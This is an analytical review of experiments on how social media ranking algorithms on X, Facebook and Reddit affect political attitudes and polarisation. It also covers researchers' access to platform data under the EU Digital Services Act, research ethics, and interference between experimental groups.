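Gauthier and colleagues formally test whether switching the algorithm on and off has equal and opposite effects, and their published estimates allow a rough version of that test. If attitudes depended only on the posts people currently see, switching off should have lowered the index by about 0.12 standard deviations. It rose by 0.02, with a margin of error from roughly −0.03 to 0.06. That range is narrow because three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as started without it. It rules out a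 reversal of much more than a quarter of the switching-on effect. If the two effects were equal and opposite, a mismatch this large would occur about 0.4% of the time.

The asymmetry in the index is therefore statistically significant, but it is not clear for every question. On the Trump investigations, switching the algorithm on added 5.5 points and switching it off removed 1. The 4.5-point difference has a confidence interval of about −1 to 10, so the two effects could be the same size. The difference is clearer for Republican priorities and only just significant for Zelensky. Use of X may also have changed symmetrically, since it rose when people switched the algorithm on and fell slightly, though not significantly, when they switched it off.

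These calculations show that the two groups reacted differently, possibly because they were different kinds of people. The algorithmic feed was the default, so the 24% who began on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more often white and more often college graduates (63% versus 56%), and they used X more for serious news.

The researchers tested in two ways whether differences between the two groups explained the asymmetry. First, they reweighted each group to resemble the other in age, education and similar traits, and the results held. Second, they used such traits to predict who would have started on the chronological feed. If the traits explained the asymmetry, people who resembled chronological users should have reacted more strongly whichever feed they started on, but they did not.

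Neither check covers unmeasured traits. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a desire for control, for instance, might lead people both to reject the default feed and to react differently when they get it. Many of the users who were switched to the algorithmic feed had also probably used it before and left, since Twitter introduced it in 2016. If first exposure has a permanent effect, some of them had already undergone it before the experiment. The experiment may instead have measured the effect of their first long exposure to the feed as it worked under Musk.

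### Accounts that people keep following

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It shows them posts by conservative activists, and some users follow those activists and keep seeing their posts even if they return to the chronological feed.

To test the start of this sequence, they used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's chronological and algorithmic feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32% and 33%. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. These results match Efstratiou and colleagues' findings in the Twitter audit from earlier that year. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (June 2026) found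 that "For You" still showed more right-leaning, toxic and political content than "Following", but no more left-leaning content.

People who switched the algorithm on followed different accounts afterwards. In this group, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. There was no similar increase for liberal accounts. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as those who left it on.

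This evidence is suggestive but comes from few people. Only 556 of those who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, so a difference of 3.7 points is about ten people. The difference is also too small to explain the whole change in opinion, because even if every one of those extra followers had turned against Zelensky, they would account for only half of the 7.4 points. Some people who already followed conservatives may have followed more of them, and the algorithm also showed participants posts from accounts they never followed. New follows are therefore a better explanation for why an effect might last than for how it began.

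The experiment also never tracked whether people who changed their minds after switching the algorithm on kept their new views after switching it off again. The claim that the effect lasts is an inference from comparing people who switched the algorithm on with different people who switched it off.

### Why might switching off do nothing?

The simplest explanation, that the algorithm has no effect, is reasonable for affective polarisation, which did not change in any of the Meta experiments or when the algorithm was switched on or off on X. Affective polarisation may still respond to a more targeted change, since *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) shifted it by moving only hostile posts. The explanation is harder to defend for opinions on policy and current events, because switching the algorithm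 on changed them on X, and that result would have to be due to chance.

A lasting effect of the algorithm would also explain the null results. By 2020 most Facebook users had spent years with it, and they kept their friends, groups and pages when their feed changed. Nyhan and colleagues say their experiment cannot measure the effects of that earlier use. They found no sign that recent members reacted differently from long-standing ones, which counts slightly against this explanation.

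Gauthier and colleagues see some support for a lasting effect in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, which cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as from the algorithm. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving before the 2020 election lowered support for Trump, though this result missed the threshold set in advance. But people who left also lost everything else on Facebook, so these experiments may simply have tested a stronger treatment than switching off the algorithm.

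Differences between the platforms could matter too. About half of the posts in the X feeds were political, compared with 7% for the median Facebook user. X's algorithm slightly increased the share of political posts, whereas Facebook's reduced it. X's algorithm also favoured one side, which could shift average opinion in a way that a balanced feed would not. But switching the algorithm off did not change political attitudes on X either, so platform differences are not needed to explain why it did not change them on Facebook. Nobody has published a Facebook experiment that switches the algorithm on for people who were used to a feed without it.

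The experiments may also have been too short to detect an effect. Suppose Facebook's algorithm caused all of the growth in American affective polarisation, about 0.6 degrees a year, and removing it only stopped the increase. After three months, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party would be 0.15 degrees narrower than among people who kept the algorithm. If these thermometer gaps have a standard deviation of 30 degrees, that is 0.005 standard deviations, about a quarter of the smallest effect the most sensitive Meta experiment could detect. A null result after three months is therefore compatible with a large effect over decades. But attitudes can change faster than this, since Stray and colleagues narrowed the gap by 1.5 degrees within six months.

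Running experiments for longer would not help measure effects that reach everyone at once. Milli and colleagues note that the chronological-feed experiment could not measure how ranking changes what people write, because both groups were reading authors who wrote for ranked feeds. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials rest on assumptions that social media easily violates when the question is about society as a whole.

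A longer version of the X experiment could at least separate a lasting effect from a difference between kinds of people. Researchers would move users of the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed for two months, switch a random half of them back, and survey everyone again later. They would also undo any new follows for some of those switched back. If opinions returned to their old level only in that group, the accounts people follow would explain the lasting effect. Nyhan and colleagues recommend studying new users as well, because they have no history with the algorithm.

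## What happens when only the hostile posts are moved?

Moving someone from an engagement-based feed to a chronological one changes the age, sources and topics of the posts they see, as well as the tone. If their attitudes then stay the same, hostile posts may have no effect, or the switch may have removed too few of them. A more targeted experiment keeps the platform's feed and moves only the hostile posts within it. Researchers can do this without the platform's help if volunteers install a browser extension, a small program that can alter a web page before it appears.

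### How an extension reorders a feed

Piccardi and colleagues used this method in an experiment on X, published in *Science* in November 2025. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes the steps.

1. **Intercepting.** When a participant opens the "For You" feed, X sends the browser a batch of about 35 posts. The extension catches the batch before the browser displays it and forwards it to the researchers' server.
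2. **Filtering.** A small language model picks out the political posts, which takes about half a second.
3. **Labelling.** A larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers eight yes-or-no questions about each political post. The post's score is the number of times the model answers yes.
4. **Reordering.** The server moves the posts that score four or more and returns the new list, which the browser displays as if it had come from X.

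The process added about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed. Control groups had the same delay but saw their posts in the original order, so the delay can't explain any difference between the groups.

The eight questions asked whether a post expressed any of the following:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- willingness to give up democratic principles for the party's benefit
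- support for violence against the other party's supporters
- support for candidates who ignore democratic practices
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to have contact with the other party's supporters
- scepticism about facts that favour the other party's view of the world

*Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (University of Washington, 2025) gives the example of a call to jail the other party's supporters. But many of the posts were probably much milder. Four of the eight attitudes (dislike, distrust, avoiding contact and scepticism about facts) tended to appear together, and those four are enough to reach the threshold. The instructions for the last question also told the model to look for posts that discuss a controversial issue "with a certain political stance", which describes most political argument. A post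 could therefore qualify without supporting anything undemocratic. By this standard, about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds (10.6% of all posts) were hostile.

### Ten days on X

The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024. At least 5% of each person's feed had to be political, which ruled out about a quarter of the people they screened. Everyone kept their normal feed for three days, and the changes then ran for seven. The 1,256 people who finished were split between two experiments, each with its own control group.

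In the first experiment, with 727 people, the software moved each hostile post down by its position times its score times ten, so a post in third place with a score of 5 dropped 150 places. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing, to avoid concerns about censorship. But most people would rarely have reached the demoted posts, because the median participant saw 94 posts a day. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%.

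In the second experiment, with 529 people, the software moved hostile posts up. This is harder because an extension receives only the posts that the platform has already chosen, as the team explains in a practical guide, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). The researchers therefore added posts picked at random from the 100 highest-scoring ones that X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning in the previous 24 hours. Exposure to hostile posts rose by 23%.

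Participants rated the other party on a feeling thermometer before the study and on the day after it ended. While scrolling the feed, they also answered short questions that looked like posts with a yellow background. The table shows the difference between each treated group and its control group, with 95% confidence intervals for warmth.

| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts moved up |
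|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Both results from the day after are only just statistically significant. They are more convincing together, because two separate groups of people moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Calmness and excitement did not change.

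Participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked at the end whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing. The researchers also trained software to predict from these answers whether a person's feed had been altered, and its accuracy was about the same as chance.

It is less clear that hostility itself caused the change, because moving hostile posts down also made the feed less political. About 32% of the posts participants normally saw were political. If other posts from the same feed filled the gaps, that share would have fallen to about 25%. Participants may have warmed to the other party partly because they saw less politics overall. The second experiment has less of this problem, because it added roughly four hostile posts a day to the 50 or so political posts the average participant already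 saw. An additional group whose ordinary political posts were moved down would separate the two explanations.

An exploratory analysis supports the researchers' explanation. People felt colder towards the other party at the end of the study if more of the political posts they saw expressed dislike of its supporters, opposition to cooperation or a biased view of facts. However, people with such feeds may also differ in other ways.

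### How long the effect lasts, and what it costs

Nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted, because the researchers last surveyed participants the day after the study ended. They reply that a platform could run such a ranking permanently. That would help if the effect holds up under constant use, but a week is too short to test that.

The differences in anger and sadness did not appear in the final survey, and the researchers conclude that they were probably short-lived. But people rated how angry they felt at that moment in the feed, while in the final survey they reported how often they had felt angry on social media over the past week. Some of the difference may have disappeared because people remember their moods poorly.

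Reports conflict on how this affected engagement. In the preprint, moving hostile posts down had no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, which covers the published version, reports that these participants spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes.

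The preprint's figures are consistent with both accounts. People whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower averaged 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in their control group. A 10% difference would matter to a company, but usage varies so much between people that it could easily be due to chance. People whose feeds ranked hostile posts higher also spent slightly less time on X than their control group, so the experiment provides little evidence that hostility keeps people on the platform.

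### Ranking for agreement across parties

Platforms could also promote posts that help opponents get along. One proposal is bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X uses the idea in Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to misleading posts.

An invented example shows how this differs from adding up everyone's approval. Suppose Republicans and Democrats rate two posts from 1 to 5.

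| Post | Republicans | Democrats | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Democrats | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Report on flood repairs | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A ranking based on the sum of the ratings scores the posts equally. A bridging-based ranking uses the lower rating, so it places the report above the attack. Even higher ratings from Republicans wouldn't make up for the attack's unpopularity with Democrats.

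Stray and colleagues tested this idea and four others in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. They invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, chose three with the help of a panel of judges and added two of their own. Their extension worked on Facebook, Reddit and X, and could add and delete posts as well as reorder them. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of these algorithms:

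- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that both parties would find valuable. GPT-4o-mini estimated how an average Republican and an average Democrat would rate each post, and a post needed at least 3 out of 5 from both. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates.
- **Uprank Bridging** reordered posts and comments according to six qualities that Google's Perspective tool looks for, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Here "bridging" describes how a post is written, whoever approves of it.
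- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same six qualities but also lowered posts that contained insults, threats, fearmongering or moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that go against expectations, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the person already saw. These made up at most 15% of the feed.

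Only one of the five was designed to move hostile posts down, so the project as a whole tests adding or promoting better material.

### What the five algorithms changed

The table shows each algorithm's effect compared with normal ranking. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the rest are in minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Affective polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
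|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | | | |

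All five algorithms were estimated to reduce polarisation, but only two of the estimates are statistically significant on their own. Adding a penalty for toxic posts seems to have made Uprank Bridging more effective, which would fit the findings of Piccardi and colleagues, but the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. The difference between Add News and Diverse Approval, which had the largest and smallest estimated effects, could also be due to chance, so the experiment can't show which algorithm is best.

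The overall result is also fragile. The 1.5-degree narrowing of the thermometer gap has a margin of error from about −3.0 to +0.1, so it is not quite significant by itself. The index that combines it with questions about friendship is significant, with a P value of about 0.02, but the researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and a simple correction for ten tests would require a P value below 0.005. The decline in users' reported experiences, with a P value of about 0.002, would meet that threshold. The evidence that the algorithms reduced polarisation is therefore statistically weaker than the evidence that they made the networks slightly less pleasant.

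Stray and colleagues measured experience by asking people whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes algorithms caused most of the decline. The researchers suggest that news can be depressing, and that these algorithms may have crowded out posts people valued.

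Several other outcomes did not change significantly: well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, and beliefs about how much violence the other party supports. Knowledge of the news did not improve significantly either, even under Add News. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Four of the algorithms reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X, while Diverse Approval reduced it on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why the effects differed between platforms. The changes amount to only seconds, but they are large relative to the little time people spent on these sites on a computer. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm cut time on Facebook by about 7% and raised it on X by about 16%.

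The published averages for time spent need some caution. The averages for all five algorithms (22 seconds less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit and 19 more on X) are almost identical to those for the two Perspective-based algorithms alone. This may be because the statistical model compares people who started on the same date, and the other three algorithms started about a month later. A simple average of the five gives 17 seconds less on Facebook, 7 less on Reddit and only 8 more on X.

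### Are effects this small worth having?

The challenge team concedes that 0.03 standard deviations is a small change. The average participant rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other, and the algorithms would have reduced that gap to about 39. The team still thinks the result matters, for several reasons.

A ranking algorithm can keep working because a platform can apply it to everyone, every day. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarisation, mostly one-off exercises, shifted the feeling thermometer by an average of 5.4 degrees, but those effects may fade. They also argue that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so a result from a six-month study should last.

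The evidence for this is weaker than the study's length suggests. By the final survey in January 2025, participants had used the altered feeds for only three to four months. More people answered the survey just before the November election (5,700) than the one in January (3,739). The November respondents had used the altered feeds for two months at most, and three of the algorithms had been running for only about a month. The paper combines the two surveys into one estimate, so it does not show whether the effect grew or faded.

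Piccardi and colleagues equate their effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, and Stray and colleagues equate theirs to two and a half. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, finds the comparison persuasive. He calls a two-degree shift meaningful in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, but warns against generalising from a heated election and users with very political feeds.

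The comparison makes the effects sound larger than they are, because polarisation has grown slowly. Reversing two and a half years of a four-decade rise leaves nearly all of it in place. A two-degree change in a survey answer may also have no practical consequences. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told the same outlet that the effect on voting and other political participation is unclear. Stray and colleagues found no change in support for violence and acknowledge that some scholars see little connection between affective polarisation and undemocratic views.

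The two experiments also agree less closely than they seem to. The 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found is a change in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues present as similar is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. About half of that narrowing seems to have come from people cooling towards their own party, which doesn't obviously make a society friendlier. Warmth towards the other party probably rose by less than 1 degree, and neither the cooling nor the warming is significant on its own.

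### What the samples do to the estimates

The extension worked only on computers, where people do little of their scrolling. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites while the extension was recording. Just over half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. Those reports may be inaccurate and include other networks, but the altered feeds were a small part of what most participants saw.

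This probably makes the estimate too low as a guide to what a platform could achieve. It may also help explain why Piccardi and colleagues found a larger effect in a week. They told participants to use X only in a web browser, and participants averaged 44 minutes a day. But an effect may not grow in proportion to exposure, so scaling up the 0.03 to match total time on social media would be a guess.

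Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, because friends would share calmer posts and writers would adapt to the new ranking. An extension that changes one person's feed can't test this. But writers might also learn to express contempt in a polite style that the classifier scores highly, which would make the effect smaller. Several team members are now building GreenEarth, which will let Bluesky users choose feeds of this kind. It should show whether people want them, but measuring their effects will still require random assignment.

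The comparison between groups is fair for the people who stayed, even though nearly half of those who installed the extension are missing from the analysis. Most of the missing people removed it within a week, and the altered feeds can't have driven them away because the algorithms did not start until people had been enrolled for at least 14 days. Later dropout was similar in every group. But the people who stayed are unusual. Fewer than 4% of the more than 250,000 people who started the screening survey ended up in the study, and people willing to let researchers monitor their browsing may react differently from those who refuse.

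The samples also lean left, with Democrats making up 62% of participants in the challenge and 66% in the X experiment. This imbalance hardly affects the challenge's estimate for polarisation. Polarisation fell by 0.026 standard deviations among Democrats and 0.032 among everyone else, so a sample split equally between the two groups would give 0.029 instead of 0.027. Other results might change more. Democrats accounted for most of the decline in reported experience, while knowledge of the news fell among non-Democrats. These subgroup results come from many comparisons, so some could be due to chance.

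### Where did the hostile posts come from?

The X experiment is good evidence that hostile political posts affect how readers feel about the other party. It does not show that engagement-based ranking put those posts in the feed. The researchers started with the existing "For You" feed and did not compare it with a chronological one. Some of the hostile posts came from accounts that participants followed, so participants might have seen them under any ranking.

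Piccardi and colleagues argue that X's algorithm probably does amplify hostile posts, because political posts get more engagement than others. Their data support only part of this. People reposted 0.68% of the political posts they saw and 0.48% of the rest. But they reposted hostile political posts no more often than other political posts, and liked them slightly less often (4.6% compared with 5.2%). A ranking based on likes and reposts would therefore favour political posts in general, but not hostile ones in particular. The comparison did not include replies, which count for far more than likes in X's formula and are the reaction most likely to boost a hostile post.

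Combining the two links gives a rough idea of how much the ranking itself might matter. In the first experiment, removing 91% of hostile posts raised warmth towards the other party by 2.1 degrees. If engagement-based ranking is responsible for a quarter of the hostile posts in someone's feed, and the effect is proportional, removing that quarter would raise warmth by about 0.6 degrees. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, which switched X's algorithm on and off, probably could not have detected an effect that small.

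The second experiment implies a much larger effect. If ranking supplies a quarter of the hostile posts, it increases their number by a third. A 23% increase lowered warmth by 2.5 degrees in the experiment, so an increase of a third would lower it by about 3.6. But the researchers added some of the most hostile posts they could find, while an ordinary algorithm would add milder ones too. The first experiment's lower estimate also fits better with the finding that switching whole feeds on X and Facebook left affective polarisation unchanged. Both estimates assume that ranking supplies a quarter of the hostile posts, which neither experiment measured.

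## Why not test these claims on the live network?

To measure the full effect of a ranking, researchers would ideally change it for everyone on a large network and see what people read, write and think a year later. Only the company that runs the network can do that, so many researchers use a sandboxed platform, a working social network that they build or run themselves and close off from the public. They give up a lot by doing so, including real friendships, real audiences and habits built up over years. Their reasons concern access, consent, interference and repeatability, and each is open to objection.

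### Experiments by permission

Companies constantly test changes to their feeds, but usually without telling outsiders. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes joint experiments with academics as rare and arranged case by case.

The best-known example is the 2020 election project with Meta. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stresses that the academics had full independence. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, independently observed the project throughout. He found the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical, but argued that the project should not be a model for others because it had only "independence by permission" (quoted in Munger, *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*).

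In such an arrangement, the company's staff change the feed and hand over the data, and the company decides whether there will be another study. Even when the company permits a study, it and the researchers may disagree about what the results mean. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta's Nick Clegg cited the findings as further evidence that key features of its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation, and that academics who had produced the studies disagreed with the company's account.

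On the other hand, permission made it possible to run experiments large enough to rule out very small effects.

Researchers can also run live experiments without a platform's permission. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to use a setting that X already offered, and Piccardi and colleagues reordered X's feed with a browser extension. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) reports that live experiments generally need a platform's help and rarely get it, and that Jenny Allen and Joshua Tucker of New York University, writing in *Science*, called the extension one possible solution. But the first method relies on a setting that X may withdraw, and the second on a batch of posts that X has already chosen.

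### What European law has opened up

Data has become harder for researchers to get. In 2023, X withdrew its free research API, which let academics' software request data. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the most ambitious attempt to make access a right. Its strictest rules apply to services used monthly by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. These include X, TikTok and Meta's networks, and the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

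Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under Article 40(12), platforms must let eligible researchers use publicly available data, but *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) points out that platforms may still screen the applicants. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request internal data if a national regulator approves them. According to European Commission guidance (2025), they must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" to the EU (such as threats to elections), and publish their results free of charge.

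The route to internal data opened on 28 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission. They had still approved none by mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. Two of its members had already taken part in a pilot scheme for such requests. In February 2026 the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, replied that the application failed five of the seven conditions, according to the team's account in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Among other things, the team had not shown clearly enough that it was free of commercial interests and would keep the data secure. Applicants also have to specify the data they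 want without knowing what the company holds, which *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes as a standoff.

Enforcement has gone further on public data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and forbidden them to collect it independently. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data until the end of June, for research on the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026).

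On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised free access, faster decisions on applications and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public posts (copy them automatically). It has until January 2027 to make these changes, and an outside auditor will then check them. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

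Researchers who do get access may find that much is missing. Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed during two elections, then looked for the same posts in the companies' tools for researchers. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the company sends to a user's browser. It left out moderation labels and signs that the company had ranked a post lower, which researchers studying ranking would most like to see.

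Better data would improve audits, but it would not let researchers test a different ranking. A researcher with every record X holds could describe what its algorithm showed people but could not give half of them another feed. The companies' own experiments are a partial exception, because they assign users at random and so would provide causal evidence. According to Bruns, researchers asked for data from these experiments when the EU was working out the rules. But companies run them mainly to improve engagement, advertising and other business results, and the data would be of limited use for studying political attitudes unless the companies had also surveyed people.

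### Consent, and treatments that may do harm

In January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to find out whether emotions spread from person to person. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014, and a public outcry followed.

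Facebook had relied for consent on the general terms that people accept when they open an account. The journal later published an expression of concern that the company might not have followed the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. The average effect was tiny, but it may not reflect the effect on the most vulnerable users. Because nobody had enrolled, the researchers could not screen out people who were depressed or explain the study to participants afterwards.

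Researchers at the University of Zurich caused a similar scandal in 2025. For months they had secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. *Public Discourse Sandbox* (Radivojevic, Reinking and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university's ethics board had advised the team to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The team told neither Reddit nor its users, and it changed the experiment without informing the board. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish the study.

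Consent would have solved much of the problem in both cases, but it is not enough for a treatment that researchers expect to increase hostility. If they are right, participants will become angrier or more contemptuous of others, and on a public network they will then reply to strangers who did not consent to the experiment. Radivojevic and colleagues argue that exposing people to divisive content on a mainstream network is often unethical even with consent, and that ethics boards hesitate because the risks are hard to predict.

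Companies change their rankings for millions of people without asking anyone. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* discusses the "A/B illusion", people's tendency to object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone.

 

The same overview nevertheless recommends that researchers consider running sensitive or deceptive experiments on their own website, because there they can obtain consent or explain the study afterwards.

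The A/B illusion is a good argument for live experiments that compare two ordinary feeds or try to make a feed calmer. It is a weaker argument for experiments that make a feed more hostile than the one people already have. Such experiments are still possible on a small scale. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, moved hostile posts up volunteers' feeds for a week.

A sandbox confines any harm to people who have signed up, and researchers can stop the experiment if it goes badly. Participants can still get hurt, though, and they may be more polite than usual because they know researchers are watching, which would make a hostile ranking look safer than it is.

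### When both groups read the same writers

Interference, in which one participant's treatment affects others, is the strongest scientific reason to leave the live network. Suppose that engagement-based ranking widens the average thermometer gap by 5 degrees. Of these, 2 come directly from the posts the ranking selects for each reader. The other 3 arise because people learn to write more hostile posts, which everyone then reads. If the effect on writing grows in proportion to the share of users who have the ranking, then for each person:

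widening of the gap = 2 (only if this person has the ranking) + 3 × share of all users who have it

| Users with the ranking | Their gap widens by | Other users' gap widens by | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.03 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 99% | 4.97 | 2.97 | 2 |
| Everyone on one network, nobody on another | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An experiment that gives the ranking to 1% of users measures an effect of 2 degrees, because both groups read the same writers. Those writers have hardly changed, since 99% of their audience still has the old feed. A larger experiment, with half the users in each group, still measures a difference of 2 because the writing becomes more hostile for both groups. The third row resembles the experiments that took the algorithm away from a small share of Facebook or X users.

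Experiments on separate networks can measure effects that a test on the live network can miss, because readers and writers on each separate network share the same ranking. Researchers randomly assign a ranking to each network, let people talk only within their own network, and compare the networks' averages. The difference then includes both the ranking's direct effect on readers and its indirect effect through changes in what people write.

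This has a price in precision. People who talk to one another become more alike, and a single quarrel can sour a whole network, so 1,000 people in 20 networks of 50 provide less information than 1,000 people who never meet. The usual formula is:

effective sample = people ÷ (1 + (network size − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between networks rather than within them. If ρ is 5%, the 1,000 participants provide about as much information as 1,000 ÷ 3.45 = 290 independent participants. With only one network for each ranking, researchers could not separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of who happened to join.

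A company could reduce interference on its own network by finding clusters of users who mostly read one another and giving everyone in a cluster the same ranking. In the example, the measured effect would be 2 + 3 × s, where s is the share of people's reading that comes from their own cluster. If s is 80%, the measured effect is 4.4 of the 5 degrees. If the feed shows so many posts from outside the cluster that s falls to 50%, it is 3.5. But this method requires control over the feeds of entire communities, which outsiders don't have on X or Facebook.

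The split between 2 and 3 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. If ranking hardly affects what people write, ordinary experiments are already nearly accurate. A sandbox may also miss the effect on writing, because strangers may not learn in two weeks what gets likes on a new network. Its result would then also be roughly 2 degrees.

### A platform that keeps changing

Researchers usually check an experiment by repeating it, but on a live network the version of the platform they studied may no longer exist. X changed its published weights within months, and Meta's emergency measures altered the ordinary Facebook feed in the middle of the 2020 experiments. Allen and Tucker warn that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger goes further, arguing that platforms change too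 quickly for replication and that it is unclear how far the project's precise estimates apply elsewhere.

Some findings have held even after the algorithm changed. X's algorithmic feed favoured right-leaning posts in 2023 and still did in the 2026 audit, although X had revised its system in between. A result about a general mechanism, such as that ranking posts by reply count tends to promote arguments, may also remain useful after X changes its weights.

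Researchers who run their own platform can freeze the software and publish it so that others can run the same experiment again, although the participants and the news will have changed. An exact copy of a 2026 feed will also become less and less like the feeds people use, so even a result that is easy to repeat can be out of date.

### Seven kinds of experiment

Condom-Tibau and colleagues compare seven ways of running experiments on social media. They illustrate most of these methods with the same question, whether warning labels on false posts make people less likely to share them.

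| Type of experiment | How it would test the labels | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | People rate posts in a questionnaire | Control over what people see | Records what people say they would do |
| Controlled environment | People browse a feed on a site the researchers built | Control, with real clicks and shares | Artificial setting |
| Ordinary accounts on a closed platform | Researchers publish posts with and without labels | Users behave naturally | Little control, and often no consent |
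| Browser extension or similar software | Volunteers see labels added to their usual feed | Real posts and real accounts | Can't change what the platform selects |
| Simulation | Software agents decide what to share | Control at any scale | No real people |
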